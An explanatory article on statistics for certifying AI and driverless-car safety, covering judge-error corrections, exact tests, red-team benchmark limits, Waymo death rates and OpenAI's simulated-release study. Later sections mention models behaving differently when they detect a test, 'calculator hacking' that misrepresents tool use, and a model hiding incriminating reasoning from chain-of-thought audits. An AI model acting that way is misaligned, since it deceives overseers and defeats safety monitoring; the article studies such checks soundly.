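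Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that unless the judge is perfect, PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which corrects for a judge's TPR and FPR as the noisy-judge test does. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as PPI, and for pass-or-fail labels no standard method has a smaller large-sample variance. The table applies their formulas to the worked example, for a model at the 10% limit. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated risk.

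| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision | Chance of certifying a model with a 7% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels only | 1.34 points | 500 | 76% |
| Noisy-judge test | 1.26 points | 565 | 75% |
| PPI | 1.09 points | 755 | 87% |
| PPI++ | 0.92 points | 1,065 | 96% |
| Judge's rates known exactly | 0.40 points | about 5,570 | over 99% |

The 10,000 judged answers are worth about 65 extra human labels in the noisy-judge test and about 565 in PPI++. The last row is the ideal case, which Feng and colleagues call the oracle. In their experiments, PPI usually missed fewer certifications than their own test, especially with poor judges, but no practical method matched the oracle.

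They suggest narrowing this gap with prior knowledge, for example that a strong judge's TPR is at least 0.8. In their trials, such limits reduced missed certifications, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But their tightest limits were within 1% to 5% of the true rates, which a real tester would not know. A wrong limit can invalidate the test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood for judges whose error rates have known bounds.

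The methods differ much more when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues took sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between chatbot answers that people had voted on, kept the human votes for a random tenth of each set, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The gap between TPR and FPR was only 0.14 to 0.46, compared with 0.85 in the worked example. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, so the widest covered almost every possible win rate. Intervals that treated the judge's verdicts as correct were narrow, but in several cases they never contained the true win rate.

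Feng and colleagues defend their test because it shows the TPR and FPR, which help a developer choose a judge. This is useful, but a tester can calculate both rates from the same human labels and still base the decision on PPI++. With enough labels for either method, there seems little reason to accept their test's lower power.

An automated judge's verdicts need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Even at κ = 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", tests on uncorrected pass-or-fail verdicts found a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of 5%. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still systematically favour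 one system, for example because that system writes longer answers.

Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system, on randomly chosen answers, and adjusting the judge only on separate data. The judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In the worked example it is 0.56. Human judgement remains the standard throughout, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats it as most necessary for questions involving value judgements, including safety. None of these corrections will resolve disagreement among the reviewers about what is safe.

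### A guarantee that needs large samples

In their abstract, Feng and colleagues say that their method "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control". Their Theorem 5.1 proves something weaker. It bounds the false certification rate by ζ plus an unspecified constant times

1/√(judged answers) + 1/√(bad human-labelled answers) + 1/√(good human-labelled answers).

In the worked example, this sum is 0.20. If the constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee only a false certification rate of at most 25%. The true rate is probably close to 5%, since all the counts are fairly large, but the theorem does not prove this. The p-value is super-uniform only in the limit of infinitely many samples, because its calculation treats answer counts as draws from a bell curve.

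Even without a judge, a pass-or-fail test based on the normal distribution can exceed its allowed error rate. Let α = ζ = 0.05 and suppose a model passes all 52 prompts. The test subtracts 0.05 from the observed failure rate of zero and divides by a standard error. If the tester calculates the standard error for a risk of exactly 0.05 (the null variance), it is √(0.05 × 0.95/52) = 0.0302. The result is −1.654, just below the cutoff of −1.645, so the tester certifies the model. But a model with a 5% risk passes 52 prompts in a row with probability 0.95⁵², or 6.9%. Because this exceeds 5%, the exact binomial test requires 59 prompts.

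Many testers instead calculate the standard error from the observed failure rate. After a run without failures, both that rate and its standard error are zero, so the difference from 0.05 looks infinitely significant. The tester will therefore certify any model with no failures, however few prompts it was tested on. A model at the 0.05 limit passes 36% of the time with 20 prompts and 95% of the time with one.

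In the versions of PPI++ that Feng and colleagues used for comparison, the weight on the judge's verdicts and the standard error both become zero if people find no failures in the small sample. The tester then certifies the model even if the judge flags half of the 10,000 answers. With 20 human labels, this happens at least 36% of the time for a model whose failure rate is at the limit, α = 0.05. These procedures keep the error below ζ only approximately, and only for large samples, although Feng and colleagues call this bound "trivial to show".

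Their test uses the null variance for the judged answers but the observed variance for the judge's rates. It can become less conservative when human labels are scarce, although they write that it becomes more conservative. In one of their examples, people labelled 25 tweets and the judge agreed with every label, including those for the three tweets that the classifier had got wrong. The measured TPR was therefore 1 and the measured FPR was 0, which makes both correction terms zero. The test then treats the judge as perfect, even though the sample included only three wrong answers.

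This can produce many false certificates when failures are rare. Suppose α = 0.05, the model's true failure rate is exactly 5%, and the judge flags 70% of bad answers and no good ones. Suppose also that the 100 human-labelled answers include five bad ones. The judge flags all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. When it does, the formula gives a cut-off of 4.6%, but the judge flags only about 3.5% of the 10,000 answers, so the model is almost certain to pass. The false certification rate is therefore about 17%, more than three times ζ.

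Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which the section on smoothing used. These bounds lead to a test with a true finite-sample guarantee:

1. Compute a lower Clopper–Pearson bound for the TPR and another for the FPR, each with an error probability of ζ/3.
2. Put both bounds into the formula for α′. The result is too high only if at least one bound is.
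3. Run an exact binomial test of the judge's flags against this lower limit, at level ζ/3.

The total chance of a false certificate is then at most ζ, by the same addition of probabilities as in Bonferroni's correction. With five out of five bad answers caught, the lower bound on the TPR is 0.44, the flag limit is at most 2.2%, and the tester refuses the model. However, the test has less power. In the worked example, the cut-off drops from 0.117 to about 0.098, so the risk at which a model passes half the time falls from 7.9% to about 5.6%.

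### When the bell curve is accurate enough

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual confidence intervals, which estimate the standard error from the observed results. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In simulations of models with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width. They consider the method adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but not for those with fewer than a few hundred.

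The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it resamples the observed results, and if these contain no failures, neither will any of the new samples. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap interval can then shrink to the single point zero, while bounds that use the range of possible scores keep their width. Hoeffding's inequality gives one such bound. Arawjo also advises strongly against the bootstrap for samples under 100.

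For small pass-or-fail samples, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which uses the null variance, as do Bowyer and colleagues. This works well for reporting a model's accuracy, where an error rate slightly above 5% in some cases does little harm. But the one-sided Wilson test is the one that certifies a model after 52 clean prompts. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. Its one-sided version requires 58 clean prompts and has a false certification rate of 5.1%.

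For a safety certificate, the exact test keeps the false certification rate below 5% without any approximation, and it needs seven more prompts than Wilson's. Critics call the exact interval too conservative, which is a fair objection when estimating an average. But a tester certifying a model with plain pass-or-fail labels has no good reason to use anything else, since the calculation takes no noticeable time.

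Where no simple exact test exists, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. With a failure limit of α = 0.05, a model at the limit would fail about 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the null-variance test's worst false certification rate near that sample size is about 5.4%. At α = 0.001, the same test would certify a model after about 2,700 prompts with no failures, and the false certification rate would be 6.7%. A test that uses a judge also needs the small sample to contain many bad answers and many judge mistakes on those answers.

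### Bounding the judge's own error

A developer may want a guarantee about the judge rather than use the judge to test a model. Developers usually get one by testing the judge on labelled answers kept out of training. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, get a guarantee from the training answers instead. They start from an existing safety judge, such as Llama Guard, and train a very small addition to it. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the judge's error on new answers, using its training error and the number of bits needed to describe the addition. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data well by luck. This resembles a Bonferroni correction that gives each possible judge a share of the permitted error probability, with larger shares for shorter descriptions.

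In one example, Lamb and colleagues shorten the description from 576 bits to 80 by storing one scaling factor for the whole network instead of one per layer. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of 10,000 training answers. Their formula gives a 95% confidence upper limit on its error on new answers of 8.0% for an 80-bit description and 13.8% for a 576-bit one. A fresh sample of 10,000 answers with the same error rate would give a limit of 5.4%, but the developer could not have used those answers for training.

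This bound covers misses and false alarms together, so it cannot replace the separate TPR and FPR in the formula for α′. It does mean the flagged share and the true failure rate differ by at most 8 percentage points. To meet a 10% limit on that basis alone, a model could have no more than 2% of its answers flagged. The bound also assumes the model producing the answers doesn't change, so a developer who updates the model has to calculate a new bound from newly labelled answers.

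## Claims about rare harm: benchmarks with no failures and driverless cars

A 5% limit may be tolerable for clumsy answers, but not for answers that help someone build a weapon or for a car that kills pedestrians. For harm this serious, α has to be tiny, and the tester will often see no failures. The exact binomial p-value still applies, and it reduces to a rule simple enough to work out by hand.

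### The rule of three

The p-value for a clean run of n independent trials is (1 − α)ⁿ, so at ζ = 0.05 the tester certifies the model if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − α) ≤ −2.996. For small α, ln(1 − α) is very close to −α, so the condition becomes nα ≥ 2.996, or roughly α ≥ 3/n. A run of n trials with no failures therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence, but no stricter claim.

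Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A hundred operations without a complication rule out only rates above about 3%. They restrict the rule to more than 30 cases, but with fewer it is just too cautious. Ten trials without a complication give a bound of 30%, while the exact calculation gives 26%.

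If the tester allows one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7; for two failures it is 6.3, and for three it is 7.8. Each number is also the average number of failures that a model exactly at the limit would have in the test. So a model with no failures can pass only if the test is long enough that a model at the limit would fail at least three times on average.

### Clean runs on red-team benchmarks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Public red-teaming benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts, such as AdvBench (520 prompts) and StrongREJECT (313). In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what a developer may conclude if a model produces nothing harmful on such a benchmark.

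A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of showing no failures on 313 prompts (0.999³¹³) and a 59% chance on AdvBench's 520. A tester who took a run with no failures on AdvBench as proof of a rate below 1 in 1,000 would therefore certify this borderline unsafe model 59% of the time.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean prompts needed for a p-value of 0.05 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of "unsafe" tenfold |
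|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that might gain if developers decided they needed more testing. But every number in the table follows from the formulas. The largest of the eight benchmarks in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, so none can support a limit of 1 in 1,000, though all but one can support a limit of 1 in 100.

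These counts assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. A standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur says this correction is approximate.

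The prompts also have to resemble those that define the risk. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another red-team benchmark, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. That comparison concerns ordinary users, and attackers may write prompts much more like those in the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

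### The evidence ratio and the "evidential ceiling"

The last column of the table comes from a different calculation. A p-value asks how often an unsafe model would produce a clean run. Kaur's evidence ratio divides that probability by the probability that a safe model would do so:

Λ = [(1 − α)/(1 − s)]ⁿ,

where α is the unsafe rate and s is the safe one. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. Kaur sets s to half of α, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim.

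A perfect score on 520 prompts is weak evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio Λ is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds between the two rates would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%.

The ratio is a stricter test than the p-value. With α = 1%, 299 prompts without a failure give a p-value just below 0.05 but a Λ of 0.22, because a model with a 0.5% harm rate would often fail at least once in 299 prompts too. Λ would equal the p-value if the safe model never failed, but when the safe model's harm rate is half of α, Λ is about the square root of the p-value.

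How small Λ should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs Λ to be 0.01 or less, which requires 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest shift in the odds that any one result can produce within a given budget. When a benchmark finds no failures, the number of prompts sets this ceiling. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts, and that a result must at least halve the odds to count as informative. On these assumptions, a run with no failures can't be informative about a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds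 of evidence.

The theorem is correct, but what counts as "feasible" depends on the budget. A laboratory that could automate a million independent prompts would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million, though its judge's errors would probably become a problem before then. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a run of 300,000 prompts contains three harmful answers on average, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 3,000 false alarms. People could check those alarms, but three harmful answers would be too few to measure how often the judge misses one.

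Kaur's comparison of a clean run with a single failure is misleading. Kaur writes that at a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure, and the abstract describes the clean run as "outweighing" the failure. But the unsafe model in this comparison would average about five failures and the safe one between two and three, so a single failure also favours the safe model. By Kaur's own formula, one failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

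Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models. If it runs two independent campaigns against a new model and both fail, the p-value is 0.1², or 0.01. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts choose each prompt based on the model's last answer.

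That p-value is valid only if the 90% applies to every unsafe model. Kaur proposes measuring it on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but the figure could be too high if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The strength of the evidence also depends on the team's success rate against safe models. A safe model survives both campaigns 81% of the time if that rate is 10%, but only 2% of the time if it is 85%. In the second case Λ is 0.44, which is weak evidence, even though the p-value is still 0.01.

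### How far a car would have to drive

The same arithmetic applies to cars if each mile is a trial and each death a failure. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In their RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their rate was no higher. With no deaths, they would need to drive 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. With one death, the report's formula for runs with failures gives about 435 million miles.

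| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a fleet with half the human death rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% |
| 12 | 1.8 billion | 82% |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the fleet were only 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving it. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

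Injuries are far more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, according to its safety pages, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the first row. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars: a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, one involving a motorcyclist in Arizona, and one involving a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first two, which each killed one person, fall within the 271.3 million miles.

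The table uses the human rate as the limit α. The injury rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and the death rate is RAND's national figure.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Number at the human rate over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's number | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1,023 | about 182 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
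| Death | 0.0109 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.43 |

The same miles are enough to settle the claim about injuries but not the claim about deaths, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a thousand injury crashes over that distance but only three deaths. Waymo's fleet had two, and that difference could easily be luck. Even with no deaths, the p-value would have been 0.052, because the fleet is still a few million miles short of the 275 million needed to bring it below 0.05. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and plans to test that claim once a power calculation shows that there is enough data.

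The national death rate is a rough benchmark for city streets. Waymo also argues for counting the vehicles involved in crashes, which raises the human rate because a collision between two cars counts twice. Even doubling the human death rate would still give a p-value of 0.07. A tester who drops the two deaths because Waymo was not to blame must also remove from the human rate every death in which the driver was not to blame.

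The injury result is much more robust. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a p-value for their cars.

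Safety comparisons also depend on what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of who caused them. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the police data on human drivers. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes that crash both because nothing touched the Waymo and because the comparison covers only surface streets.

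The figures also pool every version of Waymo's software. A low p-value therefore supports a claim about the average rate over the miles already driven, and the latest version's rate could be higher or lower.

### Using what engineers know beforehand

RAND's calculation uses only miles and deaths. Engineers may have other evidence of safety. For instance, they may have thoroughly verified a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. A Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge in its prior, a probability distribution over the possible death rates, which is then updated as the miles accumulate.

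Choosing the prior is difficult. With no deaths in the data, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, requires almost the same number of miles as RAND's 275 million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing no strong opinion, requires about 176 million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends openly using all the available information instead.

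Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less than a full prior. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, has three steps:

1. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
2. Among all the priors that agree with this statement, the method finds the one least favourable to the safety claim.
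3. It updates that prior with the road data, and accepts the claim if its probability is at least 95%.

When there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above the limit α. After n miles, the odds that the car is unsafe are

[(1 − θ)/θ] × [(1 − α)/(1 − ε)]ⁿ.

The second factor is Kaur's evidence ratio, with the engineering goal as the safe rate. A 95% probability means odds of 1 to 19, so n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(α − ε).

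| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Death-free miles needed | Chance that a fleet just above the human death rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | none | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues give the mileages for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula. Strong prior evidence cuts the distance RAND requires by three quarters. A sceptic requires more miles than RAND does, so the method can also make the test harder.

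It also requires many more miles after a death. With 90% prior confidence, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion after one death and about 3 billion after two. The exact binomial test requires 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. The Bayesian requirement rises so much because, once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior is one in which any car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues consider physically possible. A death is then very unlikely unless the car is unsafe. Waymo's record falls far short of both standards.

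(In a table comparing methods, Zhao and colleagues make the classical test look too easy. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles and one observed death, they give its requirement as 243 million miles. But a fleet at that limit would have at most one death over that distance 74% of the time. The exact test needs 1.15 billion miles, against 3.88 billion for their own method.)

Assessors can also use the method to count evidence from one software version toward the next. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to pass with 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did.

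### When the prior carries the conclusion

The last two rows of the table show the main objection, which is that almost all of the final confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test. An assessor who begins 95% confident that the fleet is safe needs no road test. One who begins 90% confident accepts a 69-million-mile test that a fleet slightly worse than human drivers would pass 47% of the time, so passing it only roughly halves the odds that the fleet is unsafe.

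A Bayesian can reply that the 47% applies only to unsafe fleets, and that these are rare if the prior is right. If 90% of fleets meet the goal and the rest are just above the human death rate, 5% of the fleets that pass are unsafe, as promised. But if only half meet the goal, 32% of those that pass are unsafe. θ plays the same role as the share of safe models in the PROSAC example, and a road test this short cannot correct a bad guess at θ.

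Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on history, using the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be free of safety faults after passing similar checks. This is reasonable for a conventional braking system with decades of records, but a new kind of driving software has no such history, and its developer benefits from a high θ. They also warn that when failures are few, conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions in the prior. The p-value avoids this dependence, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular fleet is safe. A regulator who accepts a prior should at least require the evidence ratio from the road data to be reported separately, so that 69 million miles of driving are not mistaken for the evidence of 275 million.

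Developers can also release cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small first deployment limits the early risk and each period of safe driving justifies a larger deployment. Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Before the first stage, the cars have driven no miles without a driver, so the decision to begin depends on the prior, and other road users share the risk if the prior is wrong.

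## OpenAI's simulated release: a preregistered test for new misbehaviour

A company with a popular chatbot can gather evidence about a new model's behaviour before releasing it, by having the new model answer in conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the model did after release. The third of its three preregistered hypotheses is a safety claim that no new kind of misbehaviour occurs in 0.003% or more of answers.

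### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade every answer for the kinds already on the list, and use each observed share as the forecast.

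After release, the team runs the same graders on real answers to check the forecasts. The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. It leaves out business customers, temporary chats, programmers who connect to the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. Every rate in the study therefore measures risk only in the conversations that remain.

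Replayed conversations look much less like a test than most benchmarks do. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), 5.1% of replayed ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

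The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues emphasise the cases in which a real rate changed by at least that factor between two models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in forbidden content, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, predicted seven. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 changes, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the difficult prompts predicted 16. Three of the difficult prompts' errors were ties, in which neither model had failed on any prompt.

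### Three hypotheses and two registrations

Preregistering a study means publicly recording its hypotheses, data collection and analysis before seeing the results. The inequality P(p ≤ ζ) ≤ ζ requires this kind of advance commitment, since it fails if the tester picks ζ, the sample size or the statistic after looking at the data. Preregistration can have a large effect on published results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles confirmed their first hypothesis, versus 44% of articles that journals had accepted on the plan alone.

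Williams and colleagues registered these hypotheses:

- H1: the simulation forecasts misbehaviour better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates will continue.
- H2: it forecasts better than the difficult prompts do.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs at or above a stated rate.

Only H3 is about the model's safety. H1 and H2 compare forecasting methods, and a method could pass both while correctly predicting that a model will behave very badly.

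The team first registered its forecasts on 6 March. On 20 April, after the release, it registered new forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the forecasts for the difficult prompts too weak. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7.

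| Version of the forecasts | P-value for H1 | P-value for H2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April | 0.199 | 0.0059 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.657 | 0.0469 |

Williams and colleagues publish all three rows, and say that the last H2 result should not count as confirmatory even though it is below 0.05. Without the registrations, a reader would have seen one p-value and had no way to know about the others. (The dates contain a small puzzle. The team describes the first registration as earlier than the release, but the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, is dated 5 March. A time-zone difference could explain it, and the outcome data began only on 12 March.)

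### Rebuilding the test for new misbehaviour

The null hypothesis for H3 is that at least one new kind of misbehaviour occurs at or above the limit α. The team tested it on about 700,000 real conversations from 12 to 26 March, not on the simulation. An audit searched them for misbehaviour outside the 20 known kinds, a separate review decided whether each finding was new, and a grader then counted the cases of each. The team would reject the null hypothesis if no new kind had ten or more cases.

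They allowed a total error of ζ = 5% and assumed at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so Bonferroni's correction gives each kind an error of 0.5%. The limit α is then the rate at which a kind has a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten cases.

When failures are rare and the sample is large, the number of cases follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cases is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k! if the expected number is μ. Adding up the terms from k = 0 to 9 gives 7.0% for μ = 15, 1.5% for μ = 18 and 0.50% for μ = 20. A kind of misbehaviour therefore has to produce 20 expected cases, and

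α = 20/700,000 = 2.86 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 0.00286%, or one answer in 35,000. The audit found no new kind, so the team could reject the null hypothesis and H3 stands.

A limit this low still allows many failures on a large service. If a chatbot sends 100 million answers a day, H3 could be true while a single new misbehaviour occurs more than 2,800 times a day. The test also has modest power near the limit. A misbehaviour that occurs at half the limit produces ten cases on average and reaches the cut-off of ten about 54% of the time, so the team would often have had to withhold a true claim.

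### The cap of ten and the perfect audit

Williams and colleagues expect at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour but give no reason for that limit. H3 doesn't need it, for the same reason that PROSAC needs no correction for multiple tests. If some kind occurs at a rate of α or more, the team can wrongly reject the null hypothesis only if that kind has fewer than ten cases. This happens at most 0.5% of the time, however many other kinds there are.

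The false certification rate is therefore at most 0.5%, a tenth of the bound stated in the study. At ζ = 5%, the same audit would support a stricter limit of 15.7/700,000, or 0.0022%.

The cap would matter if the audit had found something. A team that found one new kind and wanted to claim that no others exceed the limit could be wrong about any of the others, so it would have to divide ζ among them. The cap also limits the sum of the rates, which H3 does not. Ten kinds just below the limit would together affect about one answer in 3,500.

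The result assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind of misbehaviour with ten or more cases among 700,000. If the audit overlooks such a kind with probability w, the false certification rate can be as high as 0.5% + w. An audit that misses one such kind in five could therefore have a false certification rate of about 20%, and more traffic would not reduce that rate.

The evidence for the assumption is one example. GPT-5.1 showed a misbehaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues applied the audit to a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught this in advance. They describe the finding as limited evidence, based on a relatively common behaviour. One success in one attempt gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 5% on the audit's detection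 rate, so the result is compatible with an audit that misses 19 kinds of misbehaviour out of 20. To show at the 5% level that the audit misses fewer than one in 20, the team could plant 59 different misbehaviours in the data, and the audit would have to catch them all.

The audit also depends on what a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Perfect detection was already an optimistic assumption for GPT-5.4, and it would be harder to defend for Astra.

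The cut-off is ten cases because the audit can miss a few isolated examples. If the audit could reliably detect a single case, the rule of three would give a limit of 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%. That is about a fifth of the 0.0022% limit, without any additional conversations.

### Flipping signs

H1 and H2 need a different test, because the data consist of one comparison per kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues give each forecast a penalty. If a forecast says q and the observed share is s, the penalty per answer is

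−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals s. They subtract the rival's penalty from the simulation's, so a negative difference favours the simulation. The table has the nine differences for H2, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation | Difficult prompts | Observed | Difference (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 | −209 |
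| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 | −207 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 | −118 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 | +57.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 | −52.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | −14.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 | −9.35 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | +2.60 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 | +1.05 |

The null hypothesis is that the simulation has no advantage, so each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible sign patterns, all equally likely under this hypothesis. The p-value is the share of patterns whose total is at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed total.

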